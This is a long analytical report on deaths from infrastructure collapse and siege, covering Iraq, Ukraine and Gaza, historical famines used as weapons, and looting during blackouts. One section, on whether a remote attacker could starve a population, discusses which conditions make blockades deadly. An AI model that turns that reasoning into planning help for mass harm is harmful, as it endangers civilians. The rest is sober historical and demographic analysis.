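In 1999 the UN children's agency, UNICEF, ran a much larger survey with the Iraqi government, which supplied the interviewers in the center and south. It showed under-five mortality there doubling between 1990 and 1991 and staying high. UNICEF's director said there would have been 500,000 fewer child deaths from 1991 to 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compares this survey with three held after the fall of Saddam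 Hussein, in 2004, 2006 and 2011. None of the three shows a huge rise after 1990, and all put the rate in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam's government rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted.

In 2006, Tim Dyson's *On the Death Toll in Iraq since 1990* described the 1991 and 1999 data as "of fair quality" and estimated 670,000 to 880,000 additional child deaths from 1991 to 2003. He changed his mind as newer surveys accumulated. The newer surveys have weaknesses too. The organizers of the 2004 survey thought mothers were leaving out so many deaths that they interviewed every household again. But if the enormous rise in child deaths was real, three surveys all missed it, which is hard to believe.

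The fraud finding concerns the 1999 survey. The earlier survey by Ascherio and colleagues was independent, but Dyson and Cetorelli think it probably understated mortality before the war and overstated it in 1991. All three later surveys suggest only a slight increase in mortality that year.

Iraq had roughly 700,000 births a year, or 470,000 in eight months, so each increase of 10 deaths per 1,000 births means about 4,700 more child deaths. A rise from 43 to 128 deaths per 1,000 gives about 40,000, close to the published estimate of 46,900. If the rise was "slight", meaning 5 to 10 per 1,000, the toll was between about 2,300 and 4,700. The engineers' evidence of failed pumps and contaminated water is still sound, and it is still likely that some children died as a result. The claim that half a million children died is no longer credible, and 46,900 is best treated as an upper estimate.

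### Ukraine since 2022

Russia has attacked Ukraine's power system every winter since its full-scale invasion. According to the International Energy Agency, Ukraine's dispatchable capacity (plants that operators can turn up on demand) fell from about 38 gigawatts to 19 in the first year and to 12 after the attacks of spring 2024. Some of the loss came from occupation rather than destruction, with the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant alone removing six gigawatts, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine*.

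The winter of 2025–26 was the hardest so far. UA.NEWS's *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid* summarizes a report that put available conventional capacity at 10.5 to 12 gigawatts during the worst period, against peak demand of about 18 gigawatts. The UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) describes periods when people had electricity for only a couple of hours a day. It was the coldest winter since 2010, with temperatures below −4°F, and many city households lost heating for weeks.

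Russian strikes repeatedly undid Ukraine's repairs. On January 20, 2026, 5,635 apartment buildings in Kyiv had no heating, according to Global Issues' *Cold and dark* (2026). Crews had recently reconnected nearly 80 percent of them after strikes earlier that month. UA.NEWS's *DTEK Explains the Increase in Power Outages in Kyiv* (2026) reports that crews also have to leave their sites during air-raid alerts. Staff shortages at critical facilities reach 25 or 30 percent.

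Even so, the grid as a whole never collapsed, according to *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues, 2026). Ukraine's open western border helped. The paper shows that electricity imports from the European Union rose from an average of about 775 megawatts to more than 1,700, nearly a tenth of peak demand, after Ukraine raised its price caps in mid-January. Generators and grid equipment also came from abroad. But in January the Red Cross federation said its stocks of generators and bedding were running out and donors had provided only 13 percent of the money it needed, according to Bulgaria's Darik News (2026).

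The number of civilians killed by the outages is unknown. The Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv reports zero deaths from winter outages* (2026) says the city administration had no record of any death caused by lost heating or electricity, though it had recorded a few deaths from hypothermia outdoors, mostly of homeless people. Officials attributed two deaths that drew public attention, those of an 82-year-old man and an 88-year-old woman, to chronic heart disease, which does not rule out cold as a contributor. A volunteer who visited freezing apartments told the newspaper that some people could have died of strokes or respiratory failure triggered by the cold.

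Counts of cold injuries are weak evidence of how many people the attacks harmed. Ukraine's health ministry reported that 1,103 people sought emergency care for frostbite or hypothermia in the month to January 18, and that hospitals admitted 1,016 of them, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Ezernél is több ukrán lakos került kórházba a fagy miatt* (2026). The Czech report *Ukrajinci mrznou* from Lidovky.cz notes that the ministry did not explain how they became so cold. Some may have been drunk or homeless. Ракурс's *Более 50 человек погибли от угарного газа в 2026 году* (2026) reports more than 50 deaths from carbon monoxide, but faulty stoves also kill people in winters without attacks.

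The Texas blackout suggests how many deaths an official count could miss. If 200 people live in each building, about 1.1 million Kyiv residents had no heating on January 20. If a million people spent three weeks in cold homes and died at the Texas rate of roughly 70 additional deaths per million people per week, there would be 210 additional deaths. Kyiv had about 100 deaths a day before the war, so this would be an increase of about 10 percent over three weeks, which a bad flu season could also cause. Estimating the national excess is harder because millions of people have left Ukraine and the last census was in 2001.

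The attacks resumed in the autumn of 2026. On November 25, some regions had up to 16 hours of outages, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). Harasym's *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor* (2026) reports a survey of 170 Kyiv residents, which found that power, water and heating often failed at different times, so a home might have light but no water. The respondents were readers who volunteered, so they may not be typical. UA.NEWS's *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026) reports forecasts of shortages in 8 percent of hours from November to March if the weather is mild and Russia does little new damage, and in 68 percent if the attacks intensify.

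### Gaza since 2023

Before the war, Israel supplied Gaza with about 120 megawatts of electricity and the territory's one power plant produced perhaps half as much, while demand was well over 400 megawatts. After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, Israel cut off its supply and stopped fuel deliveries, and the plant shut down on October 11. By the ceasefire of October 2025, most of the territory's 2.2 million people had spent two years without mains electricity.

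Gaza's wells and desalination plants then depended on diesel and solar panels. Before the war, each person had used about 85 liters of water a day. In December 2023 UNICEF said that children newly displaced to the south were getting only 1.5 to 2 liters. The aid organization Oxfam calculated in July 2024 that the average supply for all purposes was 4.74 liters, about a third of the humanitarian minimum of 15. Such averages are uncertain because people keep moving and buy water from trucks. Israel rejects accusations that it deprived Gaza of water, and says it kept water flowing despite attacks by Hamas. Israeli pipelines did supply some water, but broken mains and a lack of fuel limited how much reached people.

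Disease then spread in Gaza, and by the summer of 2024 the World Health Organization had counted more than half a million cases of acute watery diarrhea and around 100,000 of jaundice, a sign of hepatitis A. Laboratories found poliovirus in sewage, and that August a ten-month-old boy became Gaza's first polio case in 25 years. Health workers vaccinated about 560,000 children within weeks, during short pauses in the fighting. No confirmed cholera epidemic occurred in the first two years of the war, perhaps because nobody brought the bacterium in.

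According to *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (2025), critics accuse Gaza's health ministry both of missing people under the rubble and of inflating its figures for political reasons, but recent studies have found no evidence of systematic overcounting. Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues compared overlapping lists of the dead and estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by the end of June 2024, when the ministry had counted about 38,000.

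These are deaths from violence. In July 2024 three researchers wrote in *The Lancet* that the full toll might reach 186,000. They took 37,396 reported deaths and assumed four indirect deaths for each, a ratio based on earlier wars:

37,396 + (4 × 37,396) = 186,980

Six months later, a team including the economist Michael Spagat surveyed 2,000 households in Gaza to measure the ratio that had earlier been assumed. Interviewers asked what had happened to each household member since the war began. The team estimated 75,200 violent deaths by January 5, 2025, and 8,540 excess deaths from other causes, with an interval of 4,540 to 12,500. That is about one indirect death for every nine violent ones, though nonviolent deaths had roughly doubled. The survey could miss families in which everyone had died, and it came before the 11 weeks in 2025 when Israel let in no supplies and before the famine that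 experts confirmed that August.

### Why direct and indirect deaths are hard to separate

A direct death is one caused by a weapon. An indirect death has another cause, such as diarrhea or untreated diabetes, but would not have happened without the war. Many deaths are partly both. For example, a man with a shrapnel wound may die of an infection because the hospital has no power to sterilize its instruments. Gaza's health authorities said in 2025 that about 40 percent of dialysis patients had died since the war began. Some had probably missed treatment, but others may have died in air strikes, and some would have died even without the war.

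*Measuring the True Costs of War*, a 2011 article, states that the vast majority of deaths from war are indirect, caused by preventable diseases such as dysentery and measles. This is true of many long wars in poor countries, where few children were vaccinated and clinics were scarce from the start. Gaza had high vaccination rates, a young population and many aid workers. It also suffered extremely intense bombing, which raises direct deaths and so lowers the ratio of indirect to direct deaths. Because bombing and disease vary separately, multiplying violent deaths by a fixed number is a poor way to estimate indirect deaths.

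Families' survey answers also need careful interpretation. In *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation*, a survey of nearly 2,000 households, relatives attributed 19 percent of all deaths to violence. Most of the people in the other 81 percent would have died in peacetime, so they cannot all be counted as indirect victims of the war. The number of deaths to expect in Iraq in peacetime was also disputed.

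### What the three wars have in common

The table compares the three wars on the four quantities that mainly determine the number of deaths, and gives the estimates of indirect deaths.

| | Iraq, 1991 | Ukraine, winter 2025–26 | Gaza, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Whole country, 18 million people | Most of the country, working neighbors | Whole territory, 2.2 million people |
| Completeness | 4% of power capacity left at first | About 60% of peak demand covered by conventional plants | Almost no mains power, about 5 liters of water a day at one point |
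| Duration | Months for power, years for water | Months of repeated outages | Two years |
| Outside help | Limited by sanctions, with some UN aid | Large, including electricity | Dependent on crossings that Israel mostly controlled |
| Indirect deaths | From a few thousand to 46,900 children in eight months | No reliable estimate | About 8,540 in 15 months |

The Gaza estimate is 3,900 deaths per million people, or about 8.5 per million per day. The highest Iraqi estimate is nearly 11 per million per day. Both are close to the rate of about 10 in Spain, New York and Puerto Rico. This is partly coincidence, since the Iraqi figure covers only children and may be ten times too high. Gaza's population is also much younger than Spain's, so the same death rate is much further above normal there. But even in Gaza, the failure of power and water had killed less than 1 percent of the population after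 15 months.

In each war, outside supplies kept the death toll from rising much higher. Iraq lost most of its 1991 harvest, and its government rations covered at best half of what people needed, so they still needed imported food and aid. Gaza would have run out of food within weeks without deliveries. Ukraine, which had the most open border, suffered the least hunger and disease. Where borders were partly closed, repairs depended on very small quantities of goods, such as chlorine in Iraq and diesel in Gaza. To protect civilians from a long outage, a government could store these goods far more cheaply than food.

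Repairs under attack also achieved more than many people expected. Iraq recovered two-thirds of its peak electricity output within six months without new parts, and Ukraine kept a national grid running through thousands of strikes. But in both cases, factories elsewhere in the world were still making transformers and chlorine.

### What the laws of war say

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, protects objects "indispensable to the survival of the civilian population." Article 54 forbids attacking or disabling objects such as food stores, crops, livestock, drinking water installations and irrigation works in order to deny them to civilians. An army may attack them if they feed only enemy soldiers or directly support military action, but in the second case it must not leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move away.

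Article 54 does not name power stations, but its list only gives examples. Under the general rules, a power station is a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. The attacker must still weigh the harm it expects to cause civilians. Lawyers disagree about how far this includes deaths that occur weeks later because a waterworks lost its electricity. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers the protection of indispensable objects customary law, which binds every state.

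Russia says it is trying to cripple Ukraine's arms industry. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, replied that treating Ukraine's "entire energy infrastructure as a military objective" is incompatible with the law, The African Mirror reports. He also criticized the harm from Ukrainian attacks on power and heating in Russia's Belgorod region, although his office could not fully verify it. The International Criminal Court has issued warrants for Russian commanders over attacks on the power system, according to Euromaidan Press' *2025 was deadliest year for Ukrainian civilians since 2022*. In November 2024 the court also issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defense minister, Yoav Gallant, after its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that they had deprived Gaza's civilians of food, water, medicine, fuel and electricity. Israel denies the charges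 and disputes the court's authority.

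## Starvation as a deliberate method of killing

Armies and governments have killed millions of people by deliberately cutting off their food. Nobody has done this by disabling computers or power grids, so these famines are the best evidence of what it takes to keep food from a large population until many people die.

### How the body starves

A person who eats nothing uses up most of the body's stored sugar within a day, then lives mainly on fat for several weeks. Tipton and Montgomery (2025) report in *The physiology of survival* that the body can also cut its rate of protein loss to a quarter over 28 days. When the fat runs low, the body breaks down more muscle, including heart muscle. Losing about a fifth of lean tissue damages the heart, kidneys and immune system. A person who eats nothing usually dies within 40 to 60 days.

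People die once they have lost close to half their normal weight, and the elderly die after losing less, according to *Symmorphosis through Dietary Regulation*. The Minnesota volunteers, who lost a quarter of their weight in 24 weeks, were about halfway to that limit.

A simple calculation shows how much difference a small ration makes:

Days of survival = energy reserves ÷ (energy used per day − energy eaten per day)

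Suppose an adult has 90,000 calories of usable fat and muscle and, after slowing down, uses 1,600 calories a day.

| Calories eaten per day | Days of survival |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56 |
| 400 | 75 |
| 800 | 112 |
| 1,200 | 225 |

Heavy work, cold and illness would shorten all of these times, as would the smaller reserves of thin people and children. People on the larger rations might live longer than the table suggests, because the body uses less energy as it gets thinner. Someone trying to starve a city would have to stop nearly all its food. Giving one million people 800 calories each would take about 220 tonnes of corn a day, or 11 truckloads, and would double the time most of them could survive.

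### Why infection kills so many of the hungry

Most famine victims die of infection before they reach the limit of weight loss. *What do people die of during famines* (Mokyr and Ó Gráda) explains that severe hunger weakens the immune system and drives people to eat spoiled food. Exhausted people also stop washing and fetching water, and those who leave home to find food carry diseases with them. In Connacht, one of the poorest parts of Ireland, starvation itself caused only 5 percent of excess deaths between 1846 and 1850, while dysentery and diarrhea caused 16 percent and fevers 24 percent.

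Infectious disease caused a smaller share of deaths in the European famines of the 1940s than in the Irish famine. On the Greek island of Syros, where about a tenth of the population died, records attribute more than two-thirds of deaths to starvation itself. Leningrad had fewer deaths from typhoid, typhus and dysentery in December 1941 than a year earlier, before the siege. Mokyr and Ó Gráda attribute this to knowledge of how infections spread, good housing, clean running water and plenty of medical staff. In a long collapse of critical systems, people would still know how infections spread but would lack clean running water, so hunger and diarrhea would probably kill together, as they did in Ireland.

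### When hunger counts as famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a UN-backed partnership, grades hunger in five phases, of which the fifth is the worst. According to the Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025), an area is in famine when at least 20 percent of households face an extreme lack of food, at least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

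That death rate is about ten times the normal rate for the world. In a city of one million, it would kill 200 people a day and 7 percent of the population in a year. A household can be in Phase 5, which the IPC calls Catastrophe when it applies to households, even if the surrounding area is not in famine. When data are too scarce for a full finding, analysts can classify an area as "Famine Likely," according to FEWS NET (2024), the famine early-warning network funded by the United States.

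Some researchers think the death threshold is too high for many places. Nutrition Insight's *Experts call for famine mortality measure overhaul* reports their argument, published in *The Lancet*, that the threshold was designed for rural Africa and can leave mass starvation elsewhere unclassified. It requires a fourfold rise in deaths in a poor rural district that normally has 0.5 deaths per 10,000 people a day, but a twentyfold rise in Gaza, whose young population normally has about 0.1.

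### Leningrad, 1941–44

German and Finnish forces isolated Leningrad in September 1941, and Germany's leaders chose to starve its roughly 2.5 million people. On November 20 the smallest bread ration fell to 125 grams a day, about 250 calories. More than 11,000 people died of hunger and cold that month. According to EBSCO, 3,500 to 4,000 people died each day in January 1942. That rate was about seven times the famine threshold.

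The History Reader's *Siege of Leningrad* puts the total at 700,000 to 800,000 deaths, around half a million of them in the first winter. Cartwright's *Siege of Leningrad* gives one million. According to The New York Review of Books (2018), historians cannot use the records to separate deaths by cause (hunger, disease or shelling). Many evacuees also died after they reached the countryside, so the total depends partly on whether historians count them.

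The besiegers never fully closed the route across Lake Ladoga, to the east of Leningrad. In early 1942 the Soviets evacuated about 500,000 civilians over it, according to *The Siege of Leningrad*, and trucks and boats brought food in. Death rates fell in the later winters because more food arrived and fewer people needed it.

### Soviet Ukraine, 1932–33

The Soviet state starved Ukraine while governing it. It had forced farmers into collective farms and demanded more grain than they could spare, and officials searched homes for hidden food. In January 1933 the government ordered police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for bread.

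The famine scholar Alex de Waal puts the death toll at more than three million in Tufts Now's *A new book by a Fletcher research professor details the history* (2018). Demographers' estimates range from about 2.6 to 3.9 million. For the whole Soviet Union, the economist Cormac Ó Gráda reports recent estimates of four to six million in *Making Famine History* (2007), below the seven million that the historian Robert Conquest had claimed.

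Conquest argued that Stalin engineered the famine, particularly against Ukrainians. Ukraine and many other governments call it genocide. Ó Gráda reports that later historians found no evidence of such a plan and that the harvests of 1931 and 1932 were poor. They still blame Stalin for putting rapid industrialization and foreign earnings ahead of preventing deaths. The Soviet Union exported 1.6 million tons of grain in 1932–33, enough to give more than seven million people a full ration for a year. Stalin's government could have prevented most of the deaths, whatever he intended.

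### The Hunger Plan and why it fell short

In 1941 Herbert Backe, a senior official in Germany's food ministry, planned to feed the German army and homeland with grain from the occupied Soviet Union. The plan would cut off food shipments from the fertile south to the cities and northern regions that depended on them. The planners expected tens of millions of people to die, and Nazi leaders spoke of 30 million.

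The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the Germans starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens, including prisoners of war and the dead of Leningrad. That is about a seventh of the number the Nazis had discussed starving. The toll was lower partly because Germany never took Moscow or Leningrad and had too few troops to seal off whole regions. People in occupied cities walked to villages to trade clothes and tools for food. The occupiers also fed some of the people they had planned to starve because they needed workers.

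The plan came closest to its aims in the prison camps. Germany captured about 3.3 million Soviet soldiers in 1941, and by February 1942 about two million of them had died of hunger, cold or disease or been shot. Armed guards kept the prisoners behind wire. Civilians under the same occupation could usually get to a farm, and they died at far lower rates.

### The Netherlands and Biafra

In September 1944 Dutch railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance, and the German occupiers responded by banning food shipments to the western cities. The Allies had taken the southern coalfields, so most homes lost gas and electricity that autumn. The canals froze in winter, and by early 1945 rations were around 500 calories a day.

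This famine resembles a failure of critical systems more than any other described here. Mokyr and Ó Gráda estimate that it killed about 10,000 people in the towns and cities, though many historians say 20,000. The area had about 4.3 million people, so 0.2 to 0.5 percent of them died in seven months, or 11 to 22 per million a day. The lower rate is close to the rates in Gaza and in Puerto Rico after its hurricane.

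Infants suffered most. *Infant and child mortality in the Netherlands 1935–47* reports that their deaths from digestive diseases rose tenfold, and largely credits the health system with preventing major epidemics. City dwellers cycled to farms to trade for potatoes, and families sent children to the countryside. Sweden sent flour, and Allied aircraft dropped food shortly before Germany surrendered.

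Biafra, which seceded from Nigeria in 1967, had much less help. The federal government blockaded it for 30 months and captured its ports and much of its farmland, which crowded refugees into a shrinking enclave. Church groups flew in food at night, landing on a widened stretch of road while federal aircraft bombed it. On a good night they delivered a few hundred tonnes, and 300 tonnes of grain would feed about 500,000 people for a day. Biafra's leaders rejected a land route for aid, partly because they feared federal troops would use it. Ó Gráda cites a toll of nearly one million, but other estimates run from 500,000 to three million because nobody could count the dead in the enclave.

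### El Fasher

The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, built earth walls around the city of El Fasher and besieged it for 18 months before capturing it in October 2025. At least 127,000 people fled, according to Daily Sabah's *Famine spreads across Darfur as Sudan war tightens its grip* (2026). The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) first confirmed famine there in November 2025, according to The Whistler's *Sudan Crisis*. allAfrica dates the finding to 2024, possibly because the IPC had found famine that year in Zamzam, a camp just outside the city. There is no reliable count of how many people starved.

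Many of those who escaped went to Um Baru, where 52.9 percent of young children were acutely malnourished by December. In June 2026 the IPC put 135,000 people across Sudan in Phase 5 and listed El Fasher among 14 areas at risk of famine, according to Pan-African News Wire's *19.5 Million Sudanese Face Acute Food Insecurity as Famine Risk Grows* (2026). An alert on October 12 reported malnutrition above the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur.

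Sudan's army-backed government rejected the IPC's findings in 2024 and stopped cooperating with it. The IPC's reviewers acknowledge that they have too few surveys for a full analysis, because fighters block researchers as well as food. allAfrica reports that on October 2 and 3, gunmen fired on two trucks working for the World Food Programme and killed at least one person.

### Gaza

Israel blocked almost all aid to Gaza from early March to mid-May 2025. In August the IPC confirmed famine in Gaza Governorate, which covers Gaza City. The Korea Times' *Despite improved food security in Gaza, gains remain fragile* (2026) describes this as the IPC's first famine finding in the Middle East. Reuters reported that about 514,000 people across the territory were in famine conditions.

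Israel called the famine finding false, saying the IPC had halved its malnutrition threshold to 15 percent and had no proof that enough people had died. The IPC replied that 15 percent is its usual threshold when health workers measure children's arms instead of weighing them. The objection about deaths is stronger. The famine threshold for 514,000 people is about 100 deaths a day, while Gaza's health ministry was attributing only a handful a day to malnutrition. The reviewers inferred that the true rate was high enough because many deaths went unrecorded. The ministry's count also leaves out many malnourished people who died of infections. The evidence of extreme hunger was therefore much stronger than the evidence for the death rate.

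After the October 2025 ceasefire, Israel let in more food, and in December the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine. More than 100,000 people had been in Phase 5 that autumn, according to TRT World. By July 2026 all of Gaza was in Phase 3, and acute malnutrition had fallen to levels the IPC considers acceptable. The IPC warned that "even small disruptions" to aid could reverse this.

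Israel also rejected the July report, saying it had let in 1.8 million tons of food since the ceasefire, according to Daily Sabah's *Gaza hunger crisis eases, but aid cuts threaten renewed surge*. That would be about three kilograms per person a day, far more than people need, yet the IPC found that most households ate too little. Aid groups have long disputed Israel's figures. Even if the figures are right, many families may not be able to afford the food. The economist Amartya Sen showed that people can starve near full shops if they can no longer afford to buy food.

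### What the mass killings had in common

At least 100 million people died in great famines between 1870 and 2010, almost all before 1980, according to Times Higher Education's review of de Waal's book. Ó Gráda concludes that war and totalitarian government caused more famine deaths in the twentieth century than overpopulation and economic backwardness did. De Waal goes further and traces every famine to political decisions. Ó Gráda gives more weight to harvests, noting that food was short even in the Soviet and Chinese famines.

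| Case | People cut off | Deaths | Share who died | Duration | How some food or people got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet prisoners of war, 1941–42 | 3.3 million | 2 million | 60% | 8 months | Almost no way through |
| Leningrad | 2.5 million | 700,000–1 million | 28–40% | 29 months | Lake Ladoga |
| Soviet Ukraine | 31 million | 2.6–3.9 million | 8–13% | About a year | Flight to towns, late state relief |
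| Biafra | 13 million at first | 0.5–3 million | 4–23% | 30 months | Night airlift |
| Western Netherlands | 4.3 million | 10,000–20,000 | 0.2–0.5% | 7 months | Nearby farms, Swedish and Allied food |

In all five cases, armed men controlled the territory or the routes into it, and for months they confiscated food or kept it from moving. The share of people who died was generally highest where they closed the exits and blocked aid most completely.

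### Whether a remote attacker could do the same

An attacker working only through computers could stop trucks, trains and payments, stranding food much as the German ban did in the Netherlands, but could not take the food away. In Ukraine, officials took grain from people's houses, whereas after a cyberattack the corn would still be in the silo, and hungry people could break in and take it.

Keeping people from leaving also normally takes soldiers. Without fuel, people could still walk 15 miles a day or ride bicycles, as the Dutch did. Blocking aid to one city or country would mean stopping ships and aircraft that crews can operate without the internet. The Biafra airlift, which continued for more than a year under bombing, suggests that this is hard.

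The attack's size could make up for the lack of soldiers. If power failed across a continent, people who left one city would find the same shortages in the next, and if it failed worldwide, no country could send much aid. An attacker could also hide a famine by cutting communications. Stalin's government hid its famine by censoring reports and denying that people were starving. It refused offers of outside aid, and no large international relief effort followed.

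Persistence would be the hardest condition to meet without force. Leningrad's worst month came four months after the siege began, and the table of rations suggests that even a meager supply would delay deaths further. Meanwhile, soldiers, police and farmers near a city would mostly be trying to feed people, whereas in the historical cases armed men were working to starve them. The main exception might be a region where frightened people closed the roads to protect their own food, creating a blockade that the attacker could not.

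Hunger can also kill on this scale without a besieging army. Potato blight and poor relief killed about a million people in Ireland, roughly 12 percent of the population. Ó Gráda argues that the great famine might not have happened if the blight had not struck in both 1845 and 1846.

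## Violence and cooperation after services fail

An attacker without soldiers could not seize food or close roads, so the death toll would depend partly on how people treated one another. Far more people would survive if they shared food, let repair crews work and took in strangers.

### Two expectations

Many officials, journalists and novelists expect order to break down within days. According to an old saying, civilization is nine meals away from anarchy. In William Forstchen's 2009 novel *One Second After*, an electromagnetic pulse destroys the American grid, and a small North Carolina town soon executes thieves and fights an armed gang. *Metaphors Matter* (Tierney, Bevc and Kuligowski, 2006) describes a 2005 American Red Cross campaign with the slogan "I can stop panic" and news reports that credit the National Guard with preventing looting that would probably never have happened.

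Sociologists who study disasters expect survivors to help one another and rarely panic. The US government began funding their research around 1950 to learn whether people would panic after a nuclear attack. Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, drew on more than 535 field studies by the Disaster Research Center, which he helped found. He concluded that people rarely panic and that other survivors typically make over 90 percent of rescues. Panic requires a sudden threat to life in a confined space, a way out, and nobody nearby who can help. A nightclub fire can meet these conditions, but a city that runs short of food over several weeks usually does not.

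Looting is rare in disasters, according to Quarantelli (1994), in *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters*. Surveys typically find that 70 to 90 percent of people in a disaster area have heard stories of looting, though often none occurs. Reported crime usually falls. Quarantelli limited these findings to the emergency period and to "Western type societies," meaning rich, urban, industrial ones.

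False beliefs about looting can lead to deaths. Two days after Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, the mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and control looters. Rumors of mass murder spread from the Superdome, a stadium where thousands had taken shelter, but officials later found six bodies there, none of them murder victims. Tierney and colleagues show that news coverage treated survivors first as rioters and then almost as insurgents. *Disaster Realities in the Aftermath of Hurricane Katrina* (Barsky, Trainor and Torres, 2006) distinguishes looting from taking supplies for emergency use. This distinction matters when every shop is closed and people need water.

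Some criminologists think this research has gone too far. Van Brown (2026) argues in *Forecasting Crime During Disaster* that it neglects the poverty, police corruption and anger that existed before the disaster. She also points to violence at home, which neighbors and reporters seldom see. Requests for restraining orders rose by 50 percent in Santa Cruz after the 1989 California earthquake. Police statistics can also mislead. After Katrina, officers recorded nearly half of New Orleans' looting complaints under a code based on the one for lost or stolen property. A fall in reported crime may also partly reflect that fewer people could reach the police.

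### Blackouts with and without looting

The worst looting during an American blackout began in New York on the night of July 13, 1977, in the middle of a heat wave. The power was off for up to 25 hours. Corwin and Miles (1978), in *Impact Assessment of the 1977 New York City Blackout*, report 1,809 incidents of looting and vandalism and 1,037 fires, about three times the normal number. More than 400 police officers were injured. Corwin and Miles give 2,931 arrests, while the Congressional Research Service's *The Cost of an Urban Blackout* (1978) gives 3,776. They estimate the total cost at $350 million and $310 million respectively, and both attribute 40 to 50 percent of it to the disorder.

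A 12-hour blackout in New York in November 1965 caused almost no looting, and the number of crimes fell. It began at about 5:30 on a cool evening, when many shopkeepers were still in their stores. The 1977 blackout began after 9:30 p.m., when most had gone home.

New York was also in much worse condition in 1977, having nearly gone bankrupt in 1975 and laid off thousands of police officers. Genevie, Kaplan and colleagues (1987), in *Predictors of Looting in Selected Neighborhoods of New York City*, found more looting where unemployment, violent crime and distrust of the police were higher, and less where neighbors supported one another. Wohlenberg (1982), in *Geography of Civility Revisited*, found that the number of poor residents accounted for half the variation between zones in the number of looted stores. This is weaker evidence for the effect of poverty than it sounds, because zones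 with more people probably have both more poor residents and more stores to loot.

Time's *The Blackout* quotes one young looter as saying, "Prices have gone too high. Now we're going to have no prices." Quarantelli suggested in an interview with Reason that the events might be better described as a riot than as a disaster. That is reasonable, since many looters acted openly and with their neighbors' approval, as rioters had in the 1960s. But if researchers classify every disaster with mass looting as a riot, their claim that disasters rarely cause looting becomes impossible to disprove. It also makes little practical difference to a city whether a blackout causes a riot or only gives people an opportunity for one.

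New York stayed calm when its power failed again in August 2003. Police made about 850 arrests that night, fewer than on a normal night. Murders had fallen from 1,557 in 1977 to 597 in 2003, and the police force was roughly 40 percent larger. Poverty was nearly as common as in the late 1970s and incomes were more unequal, so neither alone can explain the difference from 1977.

In Maracaibo, Venezuela's second-largest city, looting began on about the fourth day of the March 2019 blackout, and business groups counted around 500 looted shops. Many residents were already hungry after years of shortages, and the monthly minimum wage was worth only a few dollars. Shopkeepers said soldiers and police arrived late or stood by. Looting was much more limited in Caracas, which had more security forces and had suffered less from earlier power cuts.

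Puerto Rico had the longest outage, after Hurricane Maria in 2017. Thieves stole fuel and generators and broke into some shops, and the governor imposed a night curfew, but order did not break down generally. Residents cleared roads and opened community kitchens. In the mountain town of Utuado, people who had lost their bridge moved supplies across the river in a shopping cart hung from a cable. Police counted 32 murders in the first 11 days of 2018, twice as many as a year earlier, but the total for 2018 was lower than for 2017.

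Rumors of looting persisted in the neighboring US Virgin Islands. Louis-Charles, Aguirre and Kitnurse interviewed 30 households there two months after the same hurricane. A third believed there had been looting, because it had followed hurricanes in 1989 and 1995.

The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal caused very little disorder. People directed traffic and gathered around battery radios in the street, while emergency crews evacuated about 35,000 passengers from stranded trains. Spain deployed 30,000 police officers, and most people had power again by the next morning.

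| Blackout | Duration | Looting | Hardship beforehand | Trust in the state | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1977 | 25 hours | Widespread | High poverty, city nearly bankrupt | Low in the worst-hit areas | Force cut by layoffs |
| New York, 2003 | About a day | Little | High poverty, much less crime | Probably higher than in 1977 | Large force |
| Maracaibo, 2019 | Over 90 hours | Widespread | Severe, with hunger | Very low | Weak |
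| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 84 days on average | Scattered | High poverty and inequality | Low | Curfew and National Guard |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 10 hours | Almost none | Much lower | Fairly high toward police | Strong |

New York in 1977 and Maracaibo had many people who were already angry or desperate, and police who could not stop them from looting. Puerto Ricans also had reason for anger, but food and fuel kept arriving, though slowly. Neither duration nor inequality explains the differences. New Yorkers began looting within hours, while Puerto Rico, which is more unequal than any US state, stayed mostly calm for months. Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most.

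Looting made little direct difference to deaths. Corwin and Miles list two civilian deaths in the 1977 blackout, but their count would leave out most people who died of heat or illness. There was little disorder in the 2003 blackout, yet it led to about 90 excess deaths.

### Hunger over months

Disaster research rarely covers people who go hungry for a year, so the best evidence comes from sieges and famines. The anthropologist Robert Dirks reviewed famine studies in 1980 and described three stages. At first, people become more active and often more generous, and some protest. As hunger worsens, they share only with close family. In the last stage, even families may stop sharing. Not all societies follow this sequence, but it suggests that generosity in the first weeks does not reliably predict behavior in the sixth month.

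Leningrad's first siege winter had both extreme crime and impressive cooperation. Soviet police records list 1,216 murders for ration cards in the first half of 1942. If the city's population averaged 1.7 million, that is an annual rate of about 140 per 100,000 people, more than 20 times the current American murder rate. By the end of 1942, police had also arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism, most of whom had eaten people who were already dead. Hunger, cold and disease killed several hundred times as many people as these murders.

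In besieged Leningrad, young volunteers went from apartment to apartment bringing water and finding orphans. In spring 1942, about 300,000 residents cleared roughly a million tonnes of ice, refuse and sewage from streets and courtyards, which helped prevent epidemics. Cooperation also depended on the state, which controlled nearly all the food, ran the ration system and severely punished theft. Its officials ate better than everyone else.

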